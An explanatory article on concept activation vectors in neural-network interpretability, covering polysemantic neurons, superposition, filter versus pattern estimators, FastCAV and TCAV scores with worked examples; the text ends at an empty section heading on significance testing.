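# Concept activation vectors and the search for directions with a single meaning in neural networks

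## Neurons, directions and features with a single meaning

A concept activation vector is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that represents a concept people can name, such as stripes or wheels. Such vectors are used in interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's outputs by finding out what its internal parts respond to. Researchers examine individual neurons, each of which computes one number for each input, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also examine weighted combinations of neurons, hoping that some have a single meaning.

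### Activation vectors and directions

InceptionV1 is an image classifier. It computes a score for a photograph in each category of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs it learned from. The network computes these scores through a series of layers, each with many neurons. Each neuron is a pattern detector applied at every position in the image, and averaging its outputs over the positions gives one number per photograph. The list of these numbers for all the neurons in a layer is the photograph's activation vector at that layer.

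*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that excite chosen neurons, treats such lists geometrically. All the activation vectors that a layer could produce make up its activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space, and a single neuron is the special case that lies along one axis. To find out how strongly a photograph activates a direction $d$, one takes the dot product of $d$ with the activation vector $a$:

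$$a \cdot d = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n$$

The projection of a layer's activations onto a direction is a single number. For a direction along a neuron's axis, this number is the neuron's activation. We can therefore ask the same questions about a direction as about a neuron, such as which photographs produce the highest value.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Neuron 55 in the InceptionV1 layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature.

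Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a neuron fires strongly. For neuron 55, it produces cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Olah and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the neuron detects some subtle property shared by cat faces and car fronts.

The same technique can also show that a neuron that seems polysemantic has a single meaning. *Feature Visualization* describes another InceptionV1 neuron that at first seems to detect the tops of dogs' heads, but also responds to a spoon. Generating a more varied set of images reveals that it responds mostly to fur texture, and the spoon has a similar texture and colour. A set of photographs that look unrelated is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is polysemantic. The judgment depends heavily on which inputs a person counts as unrelated. Dog heads facing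 left and dog heads facing right look quite different, but a neuron that responds to both still has one meaning.

Showing that a neuron is monosemantic takes more work. Olah and colleagues gathered seven lines of evidence for the curve detectors of InceptionV1, which respond to curves of one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. They tested the neurons on synthetic curves, worked out the detection algorithm from the weights, and rebuilt the detectors by setting all the weights by hand. They concede that even this evidence does not rule out a rare second stimulus that also activates the neurons.

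Polysemantic neurons multiply the work of explaining a network. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Such neurons are common. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to label all of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2. The attempt produced short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. Some of the rest may have no pattern that a person could describe.

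### The linear representation hypothesis

Moving from neurons to directions only helps if the network's features do lie along directions. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write it as a sum. Each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, and an input that contains the features to the degrees $f_1, f_2, \dots$ produces the activation vector

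$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$$

Only this last step is linear. Working out from raw pixels whether a photograph contains a dog is highly nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues expect features to lie along directions because a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, which can pick out such a feature in one step.

The term "feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues loosely define it as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular.

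In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025. The largest group in their classification assumes the hypothesis in order to justify linear tools. They distinguish a strong form, in which every feature lies along a direction, from a weak form, in which some features do. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. These are open to dispute, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles can emerge when a model compresses features that each have a single direction. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute because it is consistent with any such counterexample.

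Lee and colleagues prefer to test one feature at a time, in a named model, layer and dataset. Their best example is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white stone. When researchers instead used them to identify whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The network did represent the stones along directions, but relative to the player about to move rather than by colour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right for the methods that depend on it.

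### Superposition

A layer with $n$ neurons can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the layer stores more than $n$ features, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when sharing a dimension reduces error in the smallest possible case. A layer has one dimension for two features, each present independently with probability $p$. If the layer stores the first feature and always treats the second as absent, the expected squared error is $p$. It could instead store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, and recover them with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This works perfectly unless both features are present, in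 which case they cancel and the readout misses both, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. If each feature is present in one input in a hundred, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

Most visual features are rare, since few photographs contain a floppy ear or a car wheel. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always present, the networks represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent they represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never represented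 more than two features.

InceptionV1 may do something similar. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in the layer mixed4c that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer they found no equally clean car detector. The car feature was spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. This is only one suggestive case, and two years later Elhage and colleagues still knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition in a neural network. They were also unsure how far their toy models would generalise to real ones.

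### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer of the classifier had two neurons and held three features: dogs along (1, 0), cars along (0.71, 0.71) and cats along (0, 1). (The 0.71 is a rounded $1/\sqrt{2}$, which gives the car direction a length of 1.) Neuron 1 lies along the dog direction and neuron 2 along the cat direction. The projections are as follows.

| Photograph | Activation vector | Dog direction (neuron 1) | Car direction | Cat direction (neuron 2) |
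| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| A car | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A cat | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| A dog and a cat | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to dogs and to cars, so it is polysemantic. The car direction is exactly right, in that cars push the activations along it and nowhere else. It still reads 0.71 for a photograph of a dog and 0.71 for a photograph of a cat. Shi and colleagues split any such reading into signal and cross-talk. For the car direction the split is

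$$\text{reading} = \underbrace{1 \cdot f_{\text{car}}}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{0.71 \cdot f_{\text{dog}} + 0.71 \cdot f_{\text{cat}}}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

Other weights would not help. To ignore dogs, the weighted sum must give neuron 1 a weight of zero, and to ignore cats, it must give neuron 2 a weight of zero. With both weights at zero, the sum cannot detect the car.

A threshold works better. If the next layer subtracts 0.71 from the reading and applies a ReLU, the result is zero for a lone dog or a lone cat and 0.29 for a car. However, this also removes any car with a strength below 0.71. No threshold works for the last row of the table, where a dog and a cat together give a higher reading than a car does. A car of strength 1.41 would produce exactly the same vector, (1, 1), so no method could distinguish the two cases from these activations alone. Superposition relies on such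 combinations being rare.

Training would probably find a better arrangement than this hand-made one. A ReLU removes negative cross-talk, which favours features that point away from each other. In one model that Elhage and colleagues trained, two neurons carry three features, with one feature along the diagonal and the other two at right angles to it, pointing in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues describe another layout, in which three directions are 120 degrees apart. Every overlap is then −0.5, and when a feature occurs alone, a ReLU recovers it exactly. Some overlap is unavoidable. For $d$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$, counting each pair twice, which is 1.5 for three features in two neurons. The 120-degree layout reaches this minimum, while the dog, car and cat directions total 2.

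A larger layer can represent many features with overlaps far below 0.71, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Why some features line up with neurons

Two of the three directions in the worked example lie exactly along neurons, but superposition doesn't require this, and in some layers such alignment would be a coincidence. The residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which each part of a language model adds its output, has no preferred axes, so features there can point in any direction. One could rotate all its activations and undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and the model would behave identically.

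Most layers of an image classifier apply a ReLU to each neuron separately. Rotating the activations would change the ReLU's output, so the neuron axes are special. Elhage and colleagues call these axes a privileged basis. Features are more likely to line up with neurons in such a basis, but they don't always. In toy models with ten features and five neurons, every neuron represented a single feature when each feature was present at least half the time. When features were present only 5 to 8 per cent of the time, the five neurons represented eight features and all five were polysemantic.

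The evidence from real image classifiers is mixed. *Feature Visualization* cites one study in which random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons, and a later one in which neurons were interpretable more often. It also reports, from direct experience, that random directions often look interpretable, though less often than neurons do.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons, and the simplest example is a rotation. If a layer with two neurons represents dogs along (0.71, 0.71) and cats along (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both animals. The two directions are still at right angles, so the projection onto each is 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that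 this is expected in a layer without a privileged basis. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, treats it as a trivial case because it leaves the geometry of the features unchanged.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance, even in models with enough neurons for every feature. According to work by Lecomte and others, described by Shi and colleagues, the random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron, and noise during training or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep them there.

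*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds some further possibilities:

- The computation itself may call for a mixture. A small network can multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ by approximating $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and taking the difference. Its neurons respond to both numbers although only two quantities are involved.
- The network may represent a feature nonlinearly, so that no direction corresponds to it.
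- The network may memorise its inputs in a dense code, rather like binary digits, with no meaningful features in it at all.

A comment under the post also suggests that the neuron may track a single concept that the researcher does not recognise. For example, someone who had never studied thermodynamics might call a neuron for entropy polysemantic because it responds both to heat and to the mixing of gases.

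The post's author has not demonstrated any of these in a real model, but thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of the polysemantic neurons people find. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured the shares in a trained network. Someone looking for directions with a single meaning can recover them after a rotation by changing the axes, but under superposition even exactly the right direction will also respond to other things.

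Researchers have several ways to find directions with a single meaning. Been Kim and colleagues (2018) use labelled examples, fitting a concept activation vector to the difference between inputs that show a concept and inputs that do not. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) starts with a single neuron and sorts the photographs that activate it most into groups, each of which yields a direction. Sparse autoencoders learn a large set of directions for a whole layer from unlabelled activations, so they need neither a named concept nor a chosen neuron.

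## Finding a direction for a concept from labelled examples

Someone who wants to know whether an image classifier represents stripes usually doesn't know which neurons to examine, but can easily find pictures of striped things. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction estimated from examples like these. Later work has largely kept this method and differs mainly in how it gets from two groups of activation vectors to a single direction.

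### From pictures to a vector

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect pictures that show the concept. The concept need not be one of the network's own categories, and the pictures need not come from its training data. For "curly", they could show hairstyles and textures.
2. Collect random pictures as counterexamples. Together with the concept pictures, they make up the probe dataset.
3. Choose a layer, run every picture through the network and record its activation vector at that layer.
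4. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activation vectors apart.
5. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures, and scale it to length 1. This vector is the CAV.

The classifier computes $w \cdot a + b$ from an activation vector $a$, with one weight in $w$ for each neuron, and assigns the picture to the concept when the result is positive. The boundary consists of the points where the result is zero. A step along the boundary leaves $w \cdot a$ unchanged, so $w$ must be at right angles to every such step, and the CAV is

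$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Most studies use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a picture shows the concept, is a common alternative.

The probe dataset can be small. Kim and colleagues tested the ImageNet category "dumbbell" using 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine. Their method identified arms as the most important concept, which agreed with earlier computer-generated images of dumbbells that had an arm attached.

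Kim and colleagues treat a neuron's output at each position in the picture as a separate axis, rather than averaging over positions, so the activation vectors are very long. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) point out in *FastCAV* that the vectors for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a common image classifier, have 100,352 axes. With so many more axes than pictures, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of pictures, including two random ones. The procedure therefore always produces a vector, and the classifier's accuracy is informative only when measured on pictures it was not trained on.

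### Relative CAVs

CAVs for related concepts often point in similar directions. In Kim and colleagues' example of brown hair and black hair, both sets of concept pictures show hair and most random pictures do not, so both classifiers learn to detect hair. To distinguish the colours, an analyst can train the classifier on brown hair against black hair instead of random pictures. This gives a relative CAV, and the projection onto it measures which of the two concepts a picture is closer to. With three or more concepts, the counterexamples are all the pictures of the other concepts. For example, a relative CAV for stripes comes from training on striped pictures against dotted and meshed ones.

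Suppose that striped pictures shift the activations by $r + s$ and dotted pictures shift them by $r + d$, where $r$ comes from having any regular texture, $s$ from the stripes and $d$ from the dots. A relative CAV for stripes against dots reflects the difference between the two groups, $s - d$. The shared texture cancels out, as intended, but the dots do not, so one picture can score higher than another because it has more stripes or because it has fewer dots. The vector is therefore suitable for comparing named alternatives, which is how Kim and colleagues use relative CAVs in many of their experiments, but it does not give a direction for stripes alone.

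### Does the vector match the concept?

Kim and colleagues first check a CAV visually by sorting pictures that were not used to train it. They sort by cosine similarity, which is the projection of a picture's activation vector onto the CAV, divided by the length of the activation vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three all showed pinstripes, and when they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties.

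These results are encouraging, but they also show that the CEO direction responds to business clothing. The vector alone doesn't show whether it represents chief executives or suits. Kim and colleagues suggest using the sorting to reveal this kind of bias in the example pictures.

Applying feature visualisation to the CAVs for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies, instead of to single neurons, produced patterns that resembled those things. Random directions often yield images that look interpretable too, so the evidence here is the resemblance to the intended concept. The people who judged that resemblance knew what they hoped to see.

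Classifier accuracy gives a more quantitative check. Kim and colleagues measured it at each layer on a held-out set one third the size of the training set. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose towards the later layers. This fits the usual view that early layers detect edges and colours and later layers combine them.

Schmalwasser and colleagues ran the same check throughout the training of a ResNet50. They started from scratch and computed CAVs for textures after every pass through the training data, at the end of each of the network's four blocks. The CAVs became more accurate as training went on. Their accuracy and the network's accuracy at its own task both jumped sharply whenever the researchers cut the learning rate. Textures were easier to separate in the early and middle layers than in the last ones. "Wave" ranked first among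 the textures in the first block and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

High accuracy means that the activations contain enough information to tell whether a picture shows the concept, but the classifier's weights can still point in a considerably different direction from the one in which the concept moves the activations.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had run into this difficulty earlier when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a recording with two channels. Channel 1 picks up the brain signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). Anyone who reads these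 weights as a map of the brain will wrongly conclude that both channels carry the signal, because channel 2 has a weight only to cancel the heartbeat. In another example from the paper, the best classifier gives the channel without any signal twice the weight of the channel that has it.

Haufe and colleagues use "filter" for a set of weights that extracts a signal and "pattern" for how the signal shows up in the channels. In the heartbeat example, the pattern is (1, 0). A filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress everything else, so its weights reflect both tasks. A good filter is what an engineer wants for a brain-computer interface, but a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs the pattern.

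A CAV taken from a classifier is a filter. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, a paper they revised in 2025, propose using the pattern instead. Let $a_i$ be the activation vector of picture $i$, and let the label $t_i$ be 1 if the picture shows the concept and 0 if it does not. With ridge regression as the classifier, the filter is the vector $h$ that solves

$$\min_{h,\,b} \; \sum_i \left(t_i - h \cdot a_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2$$

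where the last term discourages large weights. The pattern is the vector $h$ that solves

$$\min_{h,\,b} \; \sum_i \left\lVert a_i - t_i h - b \right\rVert^2$$

where $b$ is now a vector too. The filter predicts the label from the activations, and the pattern predicts the activations from the label. Because the pattern problem is a separate simple regression for each neuron, it has an exact solution:

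$$h_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}$$

For yes/no labels this reduces to something very simple. Let $\alpha$ be the share of pictures that show the concept, $m_1$ the mean activation vector of those pictures, $m_0$ the mean of the others and $\bar{a}$ the mean of them all. The label lies $1-\alpha$ above its own mean for the concept pictures and $\alpha$ below it for the rest, so

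$$\operatorname{cov}(a,t) = \alpha(1-\alpha)(m_1 - \bar{a}) - (1-\alpha)\alpha(m_0 - \bar{a}) = \alpha(1-\alpha)(m_1 - m_0)$$

The variance of the label is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Dividing the covariance between the activations and the label by this variance gives $m_1 - m_0$, the difference between the two group means. Finding a pattern therefore requires only averaging each group and subtracting one mean from the other, with no training or settings to tune.

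### Two neurons with correlated noise

Suppose that stripes raise the activation of neuron 1 by 1 and don't affect neuron 2. Everything else in the pictures, such as lighting and background, adds noise with a variance of 1 in each neuron and a correlation of 0.8 between them, so noise that raises one neuron tends to raise the other. The mean activations for pictures with and without stripes differ by (1, 0). This difference gives the pattern, which is the direction in which stripes shift the activations.

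The best linear filter multiplies this difference by the inverse of the noise covariance:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Neuron 2 carries no information about stripes, but its activation is correlated with the noise in neuron 1. Subtracting 0.8 times neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's leaves the gap between the groups at 1 and reduces the variance within each group to $1 + 0.8^2 - 2 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 0.8 = 0.36$, a standard deviation of 0.6.

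| | Pattern | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | (1, 0) | (1, −0.8) |
| Angle to the concept's direction | 0° | 39° |
| Gap between the group means | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation within a group | 1 | 0.6 |
| Separation in standard deviations | 1 | 1.67 |

The filter detects stripes better than the pattern does. If the noise is Gaussian and the groups are equally large, a threshold halfway between the group means sorts 80 per cent of pictures correctly with the filter and 69 per cent with the pattern.

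The filter can mislead an analyst who treats it as the direction of stripes. Suppose a category's score depends only on neuron 2, and adding stripes to a picture has no effect on that score. A step of length 1 along the filter still lowers neuron 2 by 0.62, so the score drops, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that stripes lower it.

Haufe and colleagues show that multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data converts it into a pattern. In this case the entry for neuron 2 becomes $0.8 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 0.8 = 0$, which restores the direction (1, 0). For ordinary least-squares regression on yes/no labels, the conversion gives the direction of the difference of means. If the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong everywhere, the filter and pattern coincide and no conversion is necessary. Haufe and colleagues say that the channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.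 A layer whose neurons share features is also unlikely to meet the condition.

Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and SVMs both tilt away from correlated noise in this way. They also describe a problem with units. If one neuron's activations become 1,000 times larger, the pattern's entry for that neuron correctly grows by the same factor, but the neuron's weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by that factor, because the product of weight and activation has to stay the same. Rescaling the activations beforehand reduces the problem, but people who train CAVs commonly skip this step.

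### Tests with inserted concepts

To find out how much this matters in trained networks, one needs concepts whose true direction is known. Pahde and colleagues built three datasets for the purpose:

- They printed a timestamp on 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs.
- They raised the brightness of 20 per cent of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups, in a dataset for estimating bone age.
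- They generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape or a red wing. All other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part.

Any picture in these datasets can be paired with a twin that differs only in the concept. The difference between the two pictures' activation vectors is the concept's direction for that picture. A CAV's alignment is its average cosine similarity with these directions.

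In VGG16, patterns were better aligned than SVM filters at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets. The filters were better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it, as the two-neuron case would suggest. Rescaling the activations improved the filters' alignment, but the patterns were still better aligned. Pahde and colleagues also looked at the neurons with the largest weights in the timestamp CAVs. Those in the pattern responded to timestamps, while the filter gave large weights to neurons that responded to other things.

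The alignment test somewhat favours the pattern because it defines the true direction as the shift between twins, which is what a difference of means estimates. The result confirms that filters diverge noticeably from this shift in real networks. Whether the shift is the right target depends on how someone wants to use the direction.

### Effects on sensitivity tests and shortcut correction

One use of a CAV is to compute the TCAV score, the share of a class's pictures whose class score rises as the activations move along the CAV. A score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. On the bird dataset, where every class depends on its defining part by design, the score should be far from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues found that patterns gave the largest possible distance from 0.5 in all three networks they tested. Filters gave smaller distances in VGG16 and in EfficientNet-B0, a smaller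 and more recent network. For some wing concepts in VGG16, noise in irrelevant parts of the image outweighed the response to the wing and gave the sensitivity the wrong sign. In the third network, ResNet18, every method reached the largest possible distance. There the sensitivity was spread over the whole image instead of concentrated on the part, which made noise in other regions less harmful.

Another use is to repair a network that relies on a shortcut, such as the timestamp on melanoma images. Pahde and colleagues trained each network further with an extra penalty, the square of the rate at which the output changes along the CAV. If the CAV points in the right direction, this should make the network insensitive to the shortcut. They tested the networks on images that all contained the shortcut and obtained the following accuracies.

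| Network and artefact | No correction | SVM filter | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The pattern performs best in five of the six cases, by a wide margin for the timestamp in VGG16, but it sometimes lowers accuracy on clean images. For the timestamp in ResNet18, clean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.76 with the pattern and to 0.82 with the SVM filter. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the exception, brightness in ResNet18, may be due to other useful signals correlated with the artefact.

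The benefits were smaller for sticking plasters, an artefact that occurs naturally in the skin photographs. When the researchers pasted plasters onto the test images, the pattern raised VGG16's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79, about as much as the best filters did. It made no difference in ResNet18 and lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0. Those two networks had hardly relied on the plasters, so there was little to correct.

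Whichever estimator is used, correction with CAVs requires labels that show which training images contain the artefact. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that such labels are rarely available. They compared several correction methods, including two based on CAVs, on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. The most consistent method added altered copies of training images and used no CAVs.

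### FastCAV and the difference of means

Training a classifier for every concept, layer and random set takes time, especially in large networks. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a shortcut they call FastCAV. It subtracts the mean of all the activation vectors from the mean of the concept pictures:

$$v \propto m_1 - \bar{a}$$

The overall mean is $\bar{a} = \alpha m_1 + (1-\alpha) m_0$, so

$$m_1 - \bar{a} = (1-\alpha)(m_1 - m_0)$$

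FastCAV therefore points in exactly the same direction as the pattern, whatever the group sizes or the distribution of the activations. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, compare the two formulas and trace the use of the difference of means as a CAV to work by Martin and Weller in 2019. The literature has several names for this one estimator, so results published under one name also apply to the others.

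Schmalwasser and colleagues present FastCAV as a replacement for the SVM and derive conditions under which the two agree. Both groups of examples must follow Gaussian distributions, with noise that is uncorrelated and equally strong along every axis. Under these conditions, the best linear filter is the difference of means. An SVM gives the same answer as this filter computed only on the support vectors, the examples that determine the position of the boundary, and most examples are support vectors when the space has many more axes than there are examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions, and the two-neuron case above violates them.

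In a comparison on eight image classifiers, with 60 concept pictures and 60 random pictures for each CAV, FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than the SVM. For one network, the SVM computations would have taken more than four days. FastCAV was also slightly more accurate at separating concept pictures from random ones in six of the seven networks that allowed a comparison. That seems to contradict the tests by Pahde and colleagues, in which filters had the advantage. A plausible reason is that estimating a good filter requires learning how the noise in thousands of neurons is correlated, and 120 pictures are very few for that.

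The average cosine similarity between the two methods' CAVs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Unrelated directions in such large spaces would have a similarity near zero, so the agreement is not due to chance. But these values still correspond to angles of about 26 to 36 degrees, not far below the 39 degrees in the worked case.

FastCAV was also more stable than the SVM. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept pictures fixed, drew 30 different random sets and compared the resulting CAVs. For the classifier Inception-v3, the average similarity was 0.80 with FastCAV and only 0.34 with the SVM, so two SVM runs with the same concept pictures could give directions some 70 degrees apart. Part of this variation comes from randomness in the SVM's training algorithm. More data helps with both methods. According to Schnoor and colleagues, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to one over the number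 of examples, both for the difference of means and for logistic regression. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 pictures per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used for the dumbbell.

### Choosing between them

Pahde and colleagues recommend using filters to decide whether a picture shows a concept, and patterns to move activations along the direction or measure what such a move would do. Their recommendation suggests using the difference of means for the sensitivity tests and corrections that made CAVs popular. This method also takes less compute and is more stable.

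The argument depends on everything else in the pictures being unrelated to the label. Unrelated noise averages out of a difference of means, but a second concept that tends to accompany the first does not. Suppose that stripes shift neuron 1 by 1 and grass shifts neuron 2 by 1, and that grass appears in 70 per cent of the striped pictures and 20 per cent of the others. The group means then differ by (1, 0.5), which is 27 degrees away from the direction of stripes. A filter can get closer by using the pictures in which stripes and grass occur separately. If the remaining noise is uncorrelated and has a variance of 0.05 in each neuron, the best linear filter is proportional to (1, 0.11), which is only 6 degrees off. With a noise variance of 1, the best filter is 23 degrees off, only slightly better than the difference of means.

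Natural photographs are full of such coincidences, which may be why classifier-based directions were less mixed up with other concepts in a recent benchmark. On portraits of celebrities labelled with attributes such as smiling and baldness, *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared each attribute's direction with the most similar direction for any other attribute. The average cosine similarity was 0.17 for SVMs and 0.82 for the difference of means, although mean-based directions were often better at removing an artificial watermark. Filters are built to cancel other signals, so the low similarity is partly expected. It shows that SVM directions are easier to tell apart, but a filter can be distinct from all the others and still point away from the shift that its own concept produces.

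## Testing whether a prediction depends on the concept

A classifier that separates striped pictures from others shows that a layer holds information about stripes, but the rest of the network may not use it. Suppose stripes affect only neuron 2 and a category's score depends only on neuron 1. The CAV is then (0, 1). It separates the two groups of pictures perfectly, yet moving the activations along it leaves the score unchanged. To test whether a prediction depends on a concept, we have to measure how the network's output changes as the activations move along the CAV. Kim and colleagues call their method for this Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV.

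### From a gradient to a score

The chosen layer divides the network into two parts. The first part turns a picture $x$ into an activation vector $a$, and the second turns $a$ into a score $h_k(a)$ for each category $k$. A small step of length $\epsilon$ along the CAV $v$ changes the activation of neuron $i$ by $\epsilon v_i$. The resulting change in the score is approximately

$$h_k(a + \epsilon v) - h_k(a) \approx \epsilon \left( \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial a_1} v_1 + \dots + \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial a_n} v_n \right)$$

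Dividing by $\epsilon$ and letting the step shrink to zero gives the conceptual sensitivity of the score for this picture:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k(a)$ gives how fast the score rises with each neuron's activation. It usually differs between pictures, because a later ReLU that passes a signal on for one picture may block it for another. A positive sensitivity means a small step towards the concept would raise the score.

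The TCAV score then summarises a whole class:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of pictures in the class with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of pictures in the class}}$$

Take a layer with two neurons, a CAV for stripes of (0.6, 0.8) and five photographs of zebras.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity | Positive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 2 · 0.6 − 1 · 0.8 = 0.40 | yes |
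| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 · 0.6 − 1 · 0.8 = −0.20 | no |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 3 · 0.6 + 0 · 0.8 = 1.80 | yes |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.38 | yes |
| 5 | (−1, 0.5) | −1 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.8 = −0.20 | no |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6.

### What the count leaves out

Photograph 3 accounts for most of the total sensitivity, but it adds no more to the TCAV score than photograph 4 does. If its gradient shrank from (3, 0) to (0.03, 0), its sensitivity would fall from 1.8 to 0.018 and the TCAV score would still be 0.6. A score near 1 therefore shows that the concept pushes the prediction in the same direction for nearly all the pictures, however weakly. Kim and colleagues chose the count because it is easy to interpret, and they note that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation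 in Concept-based Explainability* (2026), a later variant, Visual-TCAV, does so by adding a score for how much a concept contributes to the prediction.

The count also treats a sensitivity of exactly zero as if it were negative. In the opening example, the category's score does not depend on stripes, so the TCAV score is 0. It would also be 0 for a concept that lowered the category's score for every picture.

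The count loses even more information near the end of a network. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) considers a layer followed only by linear steps, so that $h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$. The gradient is then $w_k$ for every picture, so every picture has the same sensitivity, $w_k \cdot v$. Either all the pictures count or none do, so the TCAV score must be 1 or 0. In the example above, if all five photographs had the gradient (1, −0.7), each sensitivity would be 0.04 and the score would rise to 1.

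This is common. ResNet, Inception and DenseNet classifiers end by averaging each pattern detector's output over all positions and then taking weighted sums of the averages. A TCAV score of 1 at the averaging layer means only that the concept's direction makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the category's weights.

### The significance test

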